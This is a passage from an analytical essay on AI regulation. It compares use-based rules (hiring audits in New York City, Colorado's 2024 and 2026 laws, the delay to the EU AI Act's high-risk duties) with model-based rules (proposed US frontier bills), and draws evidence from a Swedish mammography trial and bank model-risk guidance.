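Real reviewers' rates would vary. Reviewers might read 2,000 cases more carefully than 10,000, or stop paying attention when errors become rare. Counting errors also gives wrongful rejections and wrongful acceptances equal weight, and omits the value to applicants of having somebody listen to them. But a law that requires review without requiring measurement of *c* and *s* gives regulators no way to tell a useful reviewer from a harmful one.

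How the work is set up affects both rates. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, argues that people need to see the relevant parts of an automated process, know what they could change, and be able to change it quickly and reverse the change. He also thinks intervening should be the exception, and that an organisation should reconfigure or replace a system that people have to correct repeatedly. He offers a design argument and no data on outcomes, but his last point is a useful correction to laws that treat the reviewer as the remedy for a poor product.

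### A trial of a whole workflow

The best evidence that AI and human review can work well together comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden. In standard practice there, two radiologists read each woman's mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, January 2026) compared this with a workflow in which AI first scored each mammogram for risk. Most mammograms then had one reader, and those with the highest scores had two. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. The researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of the two workflows.

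With AI, radiologists detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it. False alarms did not increase. In interim results, AI had reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

The researchers also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between one screening and the next. These matter because a programme can raise its detection rate by finding slow-growing tumours that would never have caused harm, whereas an interval cancer has often grown fast or been missed in an earlier reading. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. This 12% reduction was not statistically significant, so it could easily be due to chance. The trial showed that the AI workflow was no worse than the standard one, which is what the researchers had designed it to test, but it did not prove that AI prevents interval cancers.

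These results depended on the radiologists and on the rule that sent some mammograms to a second reader, so no inspection of the model could have produced them. An inspector could have run the software on old mammograms and measured how well it ranked them, but that would not have shown how radiologists would respond to the scores, whether one reader would be enough for the low-risk group, or how many healthy women would be called back. The same software might have had quite different effects in a hospital that showed its scores but kept two readers for every woman.

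The trial is striking because bad advice can mislead even very experienced radiologists. In an earlier experiment, Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from AI, some of them deliberately wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced ones, the figures were 80% and 20%. The Swedish workflow used the software to decide where a second reader would be most useful, as in the third version of the invented example. It did not depend on readers catching every mistake the software made.

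The mammography trial's success is evidence for a carefully designed workflow, not for a general duty to "have a human in the loop". It also depended on a model good enough to rank mammograms, so it doesn't show that procedure can replace a good model. A comparable trial in hiring would need a different measure of success, because a firm seldom finds out whether an applicant it rejected would have done the job well, whereas hospitals eventually learn who had cancer.

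### Paperwork and practice

Researchers know much more about what responsible-AI staff do than about whether it helps. The August 2026 review *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* covers 161 studies of people who do this work in companies. Of these, 106 used interviews and only two used controlled experiments. According to the studies, staff are more aware of the risks, the work has become more routine, and companies increasingly adopt toolkits, guidelines and documentation. But many staff still lack the training and organisational support to do this work effectively, and the tools often don't fit the product or the way the team works.

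Symbolic compliance grows in that setting, but interviews can't establish how common it is. An employee may sincerely call a review useful when it changed nothing, or a formality when it stopped a bad product. Five of the paper's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, so this is partly an industry's account of itself, though an unflattering one. They want regulators to favour rules that companies can carry out, and to demand substantive accountability rather than procedural compliance.

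A small experiment with AI agents suggests that checking whether an organisation has a procedure may be of little use if the procedure doesn't fit the task. In *When Agent Governance Helps*, Johnson and Naimi (2026) gave agents simulated healthcare tasks, such as preparing a request for an insurer to approve a treatment. Some agents received a general operating procedure of about 5,200 characters. On one capable model, the procedure raised success on approval requests from 24% to 40%, but other models gained nothing or did worse on other tasks. When Johnson and Naimi replaced the procedure with a description of what a finished job would look like in each case, success rose to 68%. These figures are rough, because there were only 25 tasks of each type and mostly one attempt at each.

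### New York's hiring-audit law

New York City's Local Law 144 is the clearest example of how a required procedure can fail. Since July 2023, it has barred employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool in advance.

The audit's central figure is the *impact ratio*, which is a group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the group selected at the highest rate. If a tool selects 30% of women and 38% of men, the ratio for women is 30/38, or about 0.79. American officials have traditionally treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 requires the employer to publish the ratio but does not set a minimum, so an employer can comply while using a tool with a ratio of 0.5, although doing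 so might break other laws.

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search 391 employers' websites for the required documents. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers may still have complied with the law. Some may not have used such tools, and the city's rules cover a tool only if it replaces or substantially outweighs human judgement. An employer can conclude that it is exempt because its recruiters make the final decision, and outsiders can't check. The experiments on human review suggest that this exemption is badly misplaced, since recruiters who formally decide may still follow the tool nearly all the time.

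The employers that did publish their audits may also be those that had favorable results. A company that finds a poor ratio has a reason to reconsider whether the law covers it, because publishing the figure could invite a discrimination lawsuit.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, an audit of how New York City enforces the law. The city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed 32 companies and found one instance of non-compliance. The state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential instances. The department relied largely on complaints and had received only two in about two years. When the auditors made test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools, 75% did not reach the right department.

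Applicants who don't know that software has scored them are unlikely to complain, so the low number of complaints isn't evidence that employers were complying. The law failed partly because of its design and partly because of how it was enforced. None of these studies measured whether hiring became fairer at the firms that commissioned audits, so the law's record is of little use in judging what a well-enforced audit with a minimum ratio could achieve. It is still strong evidence against letting employers decide whether a duty applies to them.

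### Approved for one job, doing another

A firm can follow every required step sincerely and still supervise the wrong thing. Erpenbach's *Board Oversight of AI*, a July 2026 essay on Oxford's law faculty blog, describes how a tool can keep its approval and its place on the risk register while its role changes. A company might buy a model to summarise documents and later use it to rank them. In hiring, the tool could then lose its exemption from the AI Act's high-risk duties. A supplier's routine update might change how a tool behaves without triggering a new review. Staff may also defer to a tool approved only as an aid, until its output in practice becomes the decision.

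Erpenbach's remedy is "functional continuity review", a periodic check that the system still shapes the same decision, with the same level of risk, as when the company approved it. Under her proposal, major updates, changes of supplier and new links to other software could reopen the approval. Reviewers would ask what the system now does and who relies on it, and record whether the approval still covers that use.

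She offers no data on how often roles drift, and her review could become a formality. The hiring firm could guard against that by checking its logs. If recruiters opened 40% of low-scored files in the month after approval but only 3% a year later, the tool has begun to reject people by itself, regardless of the written policy. A fixed trigger, such as the share of files opened falling by half, would reopen the approval even if no one admitted that the tool's role had changed.

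### Measuring a duty before it starts

Employers could measure their reviewers' performance now. An employer would mix a few decisions it knows to be wrong, and some it knows to be right, into the ordinary queue. It would then calculate the share of wrong decisions that reviewers correct and the share of right ones that they change to wrong ones. Airports already test baggage screeners this way, with software that inserts images of fake weapons into X-rays of real bags. A regulator could ask for these two rates instead of a statement that a qualified person oversees the system.

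Small improvements are hard to detect without a large sample. In the invented example, a researcher comparing separate sets of reviewed and unreviewed decisions would need about 36,000 decisions in each set to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall from 800 errors to 744. A single firm might never collect that many, but a vendor with hundreds of customers could.

Even if a procedure reduces harm, a *legal duty* to follow it may not, because firms may do the minimum. The cleanest test would be for a government to phase in the duty and choose at random which firms start first. Firms that start later would provide a fair comparison for a year or two, and every firm would end up with the same obligations. Researchers would have to measure outcomes themselves, because the Massachusetts figures show how misleading a firm's own reports can be.

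The AI Act will require city councils that use the screening tool, but not supermarket chains, to write a fundamental-rights assessment. This difference allows a less perfect test without any change to the law. Researchers could send both kinds of employer paired applications, one with an employment gap and one without, and compare which applicants get interviews. The results would reflect the recruiters' decisions as well as the software's output, so they would test the whole workflow.

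If the gap in interview rates narrowed clearly more at the councils than at the private employers, that would be evidence that the assessment does some good. The requirement would be hard to defend as a protection for applicants if the councils produced hundreds of assessments and the gap stayed the same. Councils and private employers differ in many other ways, so the study has to compare changes over time, which requires sending the first round of applications before the duty begins.

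## What each approach costs and who can enforce it

The New York City department that enforces the city's hiring-audit law missed most of the likely breaches. More staff would have helped, but an agency that polices the use of AI will always have far more firms to oversee than one that polices frontier developers.

| | Rules on use | Rules on frontier models | Rules on frontier companies |
|---|---|---|---|
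| **Who must comply** | Every organisation that uses AI for a listed purpose, and often its vendor | Developers of models above a threshold | Five to ten American companies |
| **What an inspector must be able to do** | Read logs, interview staff, send paired applications | Test models and interpret the results | Judge security, staff vetting and internal testing as well as models |
| **How a breach comes to light** | Usually through a complaint | Through tests, outside researchers or an accident | Through incident reports, auditors or employees |
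| **Who pays first** | The employer, bank or hospital | The developer | The developer |

### Sixty thousand employers

The estimate of five to ten companies comes from Ball and Ramakrishnan. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act see the field similarly. One of them, Scott Franklin, says the bill focuses only on a "handful of companies" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

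The United States has about six million firms with employees. If one in a hundred screened job applicants with software, an agency would have 60,000 firms to inspect. With 200 inspectors who each completed 20 inspections a year, it could make 4,000 visits a year, or one per firm every 15 years. If the agency had ten developers to watch instead, it could permanently assign 20 inspectors to each.

The agency could save a lot of work by starting with the vendors. If 100 vendors supply all 60,000 employers, it can inspect every vendor every year and test each tool once for all the employers that use it. It would still have to visit a sample of employers, because a vendor may not know whether its customers' recruiters ever open the low-scored files.

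### Scarce experts and silent breaches

Overseeing frontier developers takes fewer inspectors, but those inspectors are hard to hire. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect technical competence in government to remain scarce even with unlimited funding, and they see this as a reason to focus on a few large companies.

The Great American AI Act, a House draft from June 2026, would give the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. The center could also charge fees to large developers and to the organisations that verify their work, and could pay technical experts more than the normal federal scale allows.

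Rules that depend on a model's properties can waste these experts' time. Ball and Ramakrishnan list questions that a regulator would have to answer to apply a compute threshold, such as whether to count failed training runs or the compute used to generate synthetic training data. Developers would have reason to choose the answers that keep them under the threshold, and officials would then have reason to audit training records to check the arithmetic, which would not make anyone safer.

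Inspecting how firms hire usually takes more ordinary skills. Labour and civil-rights agencies already employ investigators of unfair hiring, who could learn to read a log of scores. This advantage disappears if the law requires the wrong information from employers. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, Texas's HB 1709 would have made businesses explain technical features of their AI systems that expert researchers might struggle to explain. Government staff would then have had to judge thousands of those explanations.

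Breaches also come to light in different ways. A frontier developer has employees who understand what it is doing, and the House draft would protect those who report violations. An employee who faced retaliation could get her job back with double her lost pay. The draft would also require developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone was in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

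A rejected applicant knows much less, because even if she finds out that software scored her, she can't see how it scored everyone else. An agency that waits for complaints will therefore miss most unfair tools. It could send paired applications itself without the employer's cooperation, which is probably the cheapest way to find breaches that no single applicant can see.

### Who is really spared

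Advocates of use-based rules are partly right that their approach leaves developers free to experiment, and advocates of model-based rules are partly right that theirs helps AI spread by leaving users free to adopt it as they see fit.

Ball and Ramakrishnan dispute the first claim. If complying with the law makes AI expensive to use, some businesses will not buy it, and developers will lose sales. Use-based laws also tend to give developers duties of their own. HB 1709 covered developers and distributors as well as business users, and the EU AI Act puts most of the work for a high-risk tool on its provider.

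Legislators can draft a use-based law to spare the company that trained a general-purpose model. Colorado's new law, SB 26-189, takes effect in January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*. The vendor of the screening tool will have to give its customers technical documentation, but the company behind the language model will not, unless it actually knows that its model has become part of such a tool. That seems fair to a developer with millions of customers, but it also gives developers a reason not to ask what those customers are building.

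The second claim is true of paperwork, since the hiring firm would have nothing to file under the FRONTIER Act. But users still bear part of the burden of model-level rules, through higher prices and features that the developer blocks or withdraws. When the Commerce Department acted against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, it addressed its demand to Anthropic, and Anthropic's customers lost both models for almost three weeks.

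A law that gives users no new duties still leaves their existing ones in place. McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026), the law firm's advice to clients on the House draft, concludes that many of the legal risks businesses face when using AI would stay the same if the bill passed. A firm that discriminated through the screening tool would still be liable, however thoroughly the government had examined the language model.

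Use-based rules may cost more in total even if each firm pays little. Suppose, using invented figures, that 60,000 employers each spend $15,000 a year on an impact assessment. Together they would pay $900 million a year, three times as much as ten developers spending $30 million each on compliance. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue from the breadth of use-based laws rather than from measured costs. The spending would also address different harms. The employers' assessments might reveal unfair hiring, but they would do nothing to stop a developer's agents from attacking another company.

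A developer can spread a $30 million cost over all its customers, but an assessment costs about as much for a firm with 60 staff as for one with 6,000. Legislators therefore often exempt small businesses, and people who apply to those businesses lose the protection.

### A job advert in Texas

A single definition can greatly increase the number of firms a law covers. HB 1709 counted anything with a material effect on access to a job or a loan as a "decision", so it also covered the smaller choices that lead up to a final one.

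Ball and Ramakrishnan's example of a vacancy advertised on social media depends on this. The platform's algorithm makes one of those smaller choices, so the business might have to complete an impact assessment just for posting the advertisement. An employer that drafts a job description with a chatbot might have to complete one too. A judge might well reject such a reading as absurd, but the employer would have to rely on that outcome. Legislators in at least a dozen other states had proposed bills based on the same framework.

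The example is flawed because Ball and Ramakrishnan describe the advertiser as a small business, and by their own account the bill exempted small businesses, as the federal Small Business Administration defines them. A supermarket chain would have been a better example.

It is also reasonable to care about the algorithm. If a platform shows a supermarket's advertisement for warehouse work almost entirely to men, women lose the chance to apply. The supermarket can't see how the platform chooses who sees the advertisement, so its assessment would be mostly guesswork. The platform could examine the algorithm once on behalf of all advertisers.

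Ball and Ramakrishnan also worry more broadly that a firm facing this much paperwork will probably let senior managers decide where to use AI. They cite the researcher Jeffrey Ding's finding that general-purpose technologies spread better through decentralised experiment. Central control is a real drawback for a tool that drafts letters, but some of it seems desirable for one that decides who gets an interview. Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves accept that assessments could be reasonable where an insurer or bank uses AI to decide claims or loans.

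Defenders of use-based rules can reply that the fault is in how the rules are drafted. SB 26-189 partly supports them. It covers technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision, meaning the output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for instance by ranking people. Incidental and clerical uses don't count. The law also excludes spell-checkers, tools that only summarise or organise information for a human reviewer, and language systems that only provide information or produce content that doesn't decide anything.

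An employer in Colorado can therefore draft a job description with a chatbot without any duty under this law. It is less clear whether the law applies to advertising the job, because the platform's algorithm processes personal data and ranks people, and the law covers actions that affect access to an "employment opportunity". Colorado's attorney general can define "materially influence" further, which could settle the question.

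The rule clearly covers the screening tool, because the tool ranks applicants. It is much broader than New York City's rule, which covers a tool only if it replaces or substantially outweighs human judgement. But because the rule excludes summaries, a vendor could avoid it by removing the score and selling only the short summary of each applicant. If the summaries mention every employment gap and omit most achievements, recruiters may reject the same people as before.

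Narrow drafting also makes exemptions more likely. Colorado's law covers healthcare but largely exempts organisations subject to the federal health privacy law, HIPAA, including most hospitals and health insurers. It also generally treats insurers as compliant if they follow the state's existing rules on algorithms. Each exemption may be sensible, since another law already applies, but a small firm could need a lawyer to find out whether it has any duties.

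### Colorado changes its mind

Colorado adopted the first comprehensive state law on AI in May 2024, then repealed and replaced it two years later, before it took effect. The two laws differ most in what an organisation must do before making decisions about people.

| | 2024 Act (SB 24-205) | 2026 Act (SB 26-189) |
|---|---|---|
| **Covers** | "High-risk" AI that is a substantial factor in a consequential decision | Automated technology that materially influences one |
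| **Before the decision** | Reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, a risk management programme, yearly impact assessments, and notice | Notice |
| **After a refusal** | Reasons, correction of data, and an appeal with human review if technically feasible | An explanation within 30 days, correction of data, and human review if commercially reasonable |
| **Enforcement** | The attorney general | The attorney general, usually after 60 days to put things right |

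Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, signed the 2024 Act with reservations about its "complex compliance regime" and soon set up a group to revise it. Businesses objected that the Act was unworkable and would burden small companies most. The state postponed the start date, which was originally 1 February 2026.

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that criticised Colorado's law by name and directed the US attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. In April 2026 xAI, which develops the Grok models, sued to block the Act. According to Levi and Ghaemmaghami's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act*, the federal government moved to join the case, its first intervention against a state AI law. Colorado's attorney general agreed to hold off on enforcement, and Polis signed the replacement on 14 May.

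Because the 2024 Act never took effect, nobody found out what its assessments would have cost or whether they would have prevented any discrimination. The repeal is evidence of how strongly businesses and the federal government opposed the law, but it is little evidence of whether the law would have worked.

Under the new law, the hiring firm must tell applicants that it uses the tool, though a prominent public notice is enough. If the tool materially influences a decision to reject an applicant, the firm must explain the decision and the tool's part in it within 30 days. The applicant can then ask to see the personal data the firm used, correct any errors and have a person reconsider the decision.

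The firm must also keep records, including which version of the tool it used, for at least three years. The EU AI Act, by comparison, lets the firm delete its logs after six months. The law does not require anyone to disclose model weights or source code.

The law sets unusually specific requirements for the reviewer. She must have the authority to change the decision and the training to review it, must consider the relevant evidence, and may not simply defer to the software. She must also know the tool's purpose, its limitations and the main factors behind its output.

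### Process at the point of decision

Colorado still regulates process, since notice, records and review are all steps in an organisation's work. Most of these requirements predate 2026. Levi and Ghaemmaghami describe human review as new, but the 2024 Act already provided for it on appeal where technically feasible. The legislature kept a version of the duties that apply around a decision and removed those that would have made firms look for problems in advance.

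The remaining requirements have some advantages over general human oversight. Only people who think the decision was wrong will ask for a review, so reviewers will probably see a higher share of errors than if they checked every case. In the invented example of 10,000 decisions, review did more good than harm only if the system was wrong more than 6.25% of the time. The error rate among contested cases could easily exceed that threshold even when the system's overall error rate does not. The notice also helps with enforcement, because applicants need to know about the software before they can complain about it.

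The main weakness of requiring individual explanations is that they deal with people one at a time. Suppose the tool rejects 1,000 applicants with employment gaps, and each receives an accurate letter explaining that her recent experience was too limited. Every letter might look reasonable, and nobody at the firm has a duty to count how many went to parents. The yearly impact assessment would require someone to look for such a pattern, though a careless firm might still miss it.

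The right to review is also weaker for job applicants than for loan applicants, because a bank can reverse a refusal but an employer may have filled the vacancy by the time it reconsiders. A firm that receives 3,000 requests might argue that reading them all is not "commercially reasonable", which would make the right weakest where the software had rejected the most people.

Fines can reach $20,000 per violation, so a firm that failed to notify 500 rejected applicants might owe $10 million if each failure counted as a separate violation. But until 2030, if the attorney general thinks a firm can correct the problem, he must first give it 60 days to do so, unless it broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. An employer that expects a visit every 15 years, followed by a warning, has little financial reason to comply before the warning. Applicants can't sue under this law either.

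Applicants can still sue under Colorado's laws against discrimination, and the new statute may help them. It divides liability between vendor and employer according to fault, and voids contract terms that would make one pay for the other's discrimination. An applicant's lawyer could also use three years of records. Knowing this, a firm may decide to look for patterns of discrimination after all.

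The attorney general must finish the detailed rules on explanations by 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine warned after the law passed that xAI might seek a new injunction, which could delay the start.

### Europe postpones the harder half

The EU kept its duties on high-risk uses but delayed them. Regulation 2026/1744, the amendment that came into force in July 2026, moved the start date for listed uses such as hiring from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as toys and lifts, it moved the start date from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The duties for general-purpose models, which had applied since August 2025, stayed in force.

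The European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, mainly because standards bodies were late with the technical standards that would tell vendors how to comply, and many member states had been slow to name enforcement authorities. The Commission argued that starting on time would have left companies with higher costs and no clear way to meet their obligations.

Digital-rights groups, including European Digital Rights, condemned the wider package of changes as a rollback of people's protections. Their case is stronger than the 16-month delay suggests, because under the Act's transitional rules a system already on the market when the duties begin generally stays exempt until its design changes significantly. A vendor that sells its screening tool in November 2027 could therefore avoid the duties for years. The delay also rewards the governments and standards bodies that missed their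 deadlines, and penalises vendors that spent money to be ready in 2026.

The official reasons are still plausible, and they fit the difference in numbers. The Commission is the main enforcer for general-purpose models and deals with a limited group of developers. For high-risk uses, 27 countries have to find and train officials to supervise many thousands of vendors and deployers. It is not surprising that the rules for general-purpose models were ready sooner. This doesn't show that they work better, since the Commission gained the power to fine developers only in August 2026.

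### Washington takes the models, the states keep the uses

In the United States, the distinction between models and uses may also determine whether the states or the federal government can make the rules. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft on 4 June 2026. It would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would not override state laws on the use or deployment of AI, laws that apply to everyone, or the right to sue under common law.

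DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) quotes the sponsors' argument for a national rule: "Risks created by AI don't stop at state lines." This is a good argument about models, because a company trains a model in one state and people use it in all 50. It applies less well to hiring, where the employer and most of its applicants are often in the same state, and where Colorado can protect its residents without changing anything in Texas.

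Trahan's office said the draft would displace several state laws, including the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of another California law on watermarks in AI-generated content. According to McGuireWoods, states would keep many of their rules on AI in employment, privacy, consumer protection, healthcare and financial services. State attorneys general could also help enforce the new federal duties.

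This division matches what each level of government can do reasonably well. States would struggle to each hire a team able to evaluate a frontier model, but they already have labour, insurance and consumer agencies that handle local complaints. The line is hard to draw, though, as American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* points out. Colorado's new law regulates how employers use screening tools, which looks safe. It also requires the tools' developers to describe their categories of training data to customers. If California's law on training data regulates development, a developer could argue that this part of Colorado's law does too. Colorado employers might then still have to explain their decisions, without developers having to supply the information they need to do so.

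Critics objected mainly to the loss of state power. Brad Carson, a former congressman who heads Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the draft would be a "generational mistake" that turned the current floor for state laws into a federal ceiling. The Alliance for Secure AI, another safety group, welcomed the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but thought it offered too little in exchange. Industry and labour groups also opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

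Carson's objection is most persuasive for risks that change quickly. In April 2026 Anthropic thought its Mythos model was too dangerous for general release, and by December the public could download a Chinese model with similar hacking ability. If Congress wrote a weak rule, a state that noticed the weakness after six months would have to wait another two and a half years to act.

The draft went no further. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that in July its sponsors and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act, a separate bill drawn from it. The new bill would override much less state law because it covers only catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. California's law on training data would probably survive. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), the bill expressly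 preserves state rules on deployers, laws protecting minors, and rules on what state governments buy and use. The summary mentions no three-year limit, so the narrower override could last longer.

The bill was still in committee in early September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). If it lapses in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects that Democratic control of both chambers could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight, but will not end the patchwork of state laws. Any bill also needs the president's signature or enough votes to override his veto. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) hopes that the threat of a veto will push Congress towards lighter rules.

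Even a federal statute that left the regulation of AI use to the states would not fully protect their laws. Colorado's 2024 Act regulated use, and the federal government still challenged it in court. Nothing in either bill's summary would prevent the Justice Department from challenging similar state laws.

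## How the two approaches can be combined

If Congress regulates models and the states regulate uses, the two sets of rules have to fit together. Maldonado, in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, would keep them separate but have them refer to each other where appropriate. She points out that the frontier laws address mass casualties and billion-dollar damage, whereas laws on discrimination and surveillance address how people use a system. Dividing the rules this way is difficult because some failures begin in the model but cause harm in a workflow that the developer has never seen.

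Each kind of rule also makes up for a weakness in the other. The firm that screens job applicants has no practical way to find out that the language model behind its tool can write working exploits, and the model's developer can't find out that the firm's recruiters have stopped opening the low-scored files. The Swedish mammography trial needed both a model that ranked mammograms well and a sensible rule for deciding which ones got a second reader.

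### See it, change it, prove it

A legislator can assign most duties by asking who can see the risk, who can change it, and who can prove to an inspector that they changed it. If one organisation can do all three, it should have the duty.

When one party can see a risk and another can reduce it, the first should have to tell the second, who should have to act. The "least cost avoider" principle that Narayanan and Kapoor cite leaves out the duty to tell, so the company that could fix a fault most cheaply may never hear about it.

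The question of how to prove compliance mainly affects how legislators word a duty. It is hard to check whether a recruiter considered each application carefully, but easier to check how many planted errors the recruiter caught.

For the job-screening firm, the test gives these results:

| Problem | Who has the duty | What they must do | What an inspector checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hazardous capability:** the language model can write working exploits | The model's developer | Test for the ability before release, then remove it or block access to it | Test results with and without the safeguard, which an outside assessor can repeat |
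| **Biased ranking:** the tool marks people down for employment gaps | The vendor, with interview figures from employers | Keep the difference in scores below a fixed limit | Paired applications that the inspector submits herself |
| **Silent model update:** the developer changes the model without telling anyone | The developer for the notice, the vendor for new tests | Warn customers before the change; test the tool again before using the new version | Dated notices, version numbers in the logs, a test result for each version |
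| **A reviewer who approves everything** | The hiring firm | Give reviewers time and authority, and measure their work with planted errors | The share of files opened and of planted errors corrected |
| **An applicant who wants to appeal** | The hiring firm | Tell her about the tool, explain the decision, and have someone with the power to reverse it look again before the job is filled | Dates of requests and replies, and the share of decisions reversed |

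Biased ranking is the most debatable of these. The bias may come from the language model's training, which the vendor can't alter. But the vendor chose the model and wrote the instructions, and it can change either or stop selling the score. Engler (2022) argued in *To Regulate General Purpose AI, Make the Model Move* that a developer can improve a general-purpose model without making it fair in any particular job, because customers may use the same model to search legal documents, write advertisements or grade essays. The vendor should therefore be responsible for bias that it did not cause, and the developer should have to help the vendor find the source.

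Rules sometimes need to place duties on more than one company, because a developer can update a model without the vendor knowing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the vendor's tool recommends anyone who scores 70 or more, which is usually 200 of every 1,000 applicants. The developer then replaces the language model with a better one that grades more strictly. Every score falls by five points, so only 130 applicants reach 70 and the other 70 lose their recommendation. The ranking is unchanged, the developer's own tests may show an improvement, and the recruiters see only a shorter list. The vendor could have moved the cut-off but didn't know about the update, which the developer made without knowing the cut-off.

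### What has to pass between developer and deployer

The two approaches work together only if information passes in both directions. The vendor first needs documents about the model it rents, and Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires the model's developer to supply them and keep them up to date. Colorado will require documents from the vendor, but seldom from the company that developed the language model.

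Almada (2023), in *Governing the Black Box of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that such disclosure has to come before technical explanations, because companies can manipulate an explanation more easily when nobody knows how they built and use the system. If the vendor has already disclosed that its tool rewards continuous employment, the applicant's lawyer can learn much more from a rejection letter that cites "limited recent experience."

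Reports of problems have to go the other way, from the companies using a model back to its developer. The AI Act requires reports from the hiring firm and from developers of models with systemic risk, but it doesn't as explicitly require the vendor between them to tell the developer. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to report problems, but don't require a developer's customers to tell it anything.

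Notice of updates is the least developed of the three. SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, but publishing a report doesn't give individual vendors advance notice of the change. The AI Act requires a vendor to reassess its tool after a substantial modification, but the vendor can do this only if it learns of the modification. Employers in Colorado will have to record which version of the tool they used, so an investigator could at least reconstruct events afterwards.

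A law could fill this gap without much burden on the developer by requiring, say, 30 days' notice of a change and keeping the old version available until then. The notice could also trigger Erpenbach's review of whether a tool still does the job its buyer approved. Urgent repairs would need an exception. When Anthropic added a classifier to block the jailbreak that led to the government's action in June, a month's delay would have helped only attackers.

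### Where the chain breaks

These duties assume that the developer knows roughly what its customers do, but the developer of a general-purpose model often doesn't. If it receives a complaint that "the tool rejects parents", it may not be able to tell whether the fault is in the model's weights or in instructions it has never seen.

Engler proposed requiring any developer that wanted to sell a model for hiring, medicine or another high-risk use to give the vendor the model's weights, along with documents about the data and training. The vendor could then test the model as much as it liked, remove parts of it or retrain it. He wrote that this is difficult when vendors rent access, because the developer limits what they can change and charges them for every test. A vendor that held the model could take full responsibility for the result, and regulators would have only one company to deal with.

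Engler admitted that his proposal would not address misuse and would probably make it mildly worse. "Mildly" was reasonable in November 2022, but is too optimistic for models that can break into computer networks. Handing over the weights would also remove the safeguards that Anthropic runs alongside Fable, and a small vendor might not have the hardware to run a very large model. Engler's account of the problem holds up better than his solution. A developer could meet much of the vendor's need by offering fixed versions of its model and cheap access for testing, while a trusted auditor examined the weights on the developer's premises.

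Open-weight models already give vendors most of what Engler wanted, and they prevent silent updates, since a downloaded file doesn't change until the vendor replaces it. But the developer has no list of the people who downloaded the file, so it can't warn them of a fault it finds later, and they have no duty to report back. Because the AI Act relaxes its documentation rules for many open-source models, a vendor that builds a hiring tool on one may have full access to the weights but very little information about the training data. The vendor would have to do more of its own testing, and a regulator would be right to require it.

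### How banks combined the two

American banks have worked under a combined approach since 2011. That year, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, jointly issued *Guidance on Model Risk Management*, known as SR 11-7. It defines "model" more broadly than AI researchers do, as any method that applies statistical, economic or similar theories to turn data into numerical estimates. A typical example is a formula that predicts which borrowers will default. The guidance covers harm caused by errors in a model as well as harm caused by people who use a sound model for the wrong purpose or misunderstand its limits.

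A bank that follows it checks each model in three ways:

1. It reviews the design. For the loan formula, reviewers ask why the developers chose those variables and whether the data resemble the bank's own borrowers.
2. It monitors the formula in use, checking that the inputs are still accurate and that any use beyond the original purpose is valid.
3. It compares predictions with results. If the formula predicted that 2% of a group would default and 5% did, the bank has to find out why.

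People with no stake in the outcome should do this work or check it, at least once a year and after any material change. The guidance calls this "effective challenge", and it requires the right incentives, enough competence and enough influence to get a model changed. The full text, which the federal deposit insurer also adopted (FDIC, 2024), gives a bank's control staff authority to restrict a model's use. If the faults are too severe to fix, the bank should reject the model.

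The full text also treats human overrides as evidence about the model. If loan officers often reverse the formula's decisions, or if their reversals consistently turn out better, the formula probably needs rebuilding. AI laws that require a human reviewer rarely use this information.

Banks have to validate their own use of a vendor's product even if the vendor won't show them the code. They should ask for evidence about its design, test results and known limitations, then vary the inputs and compare the outputs with those of other models. They should also plan for losing the product. Such a plan might have helped Anthropic's customers in June, when they lost Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

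### Did it work?

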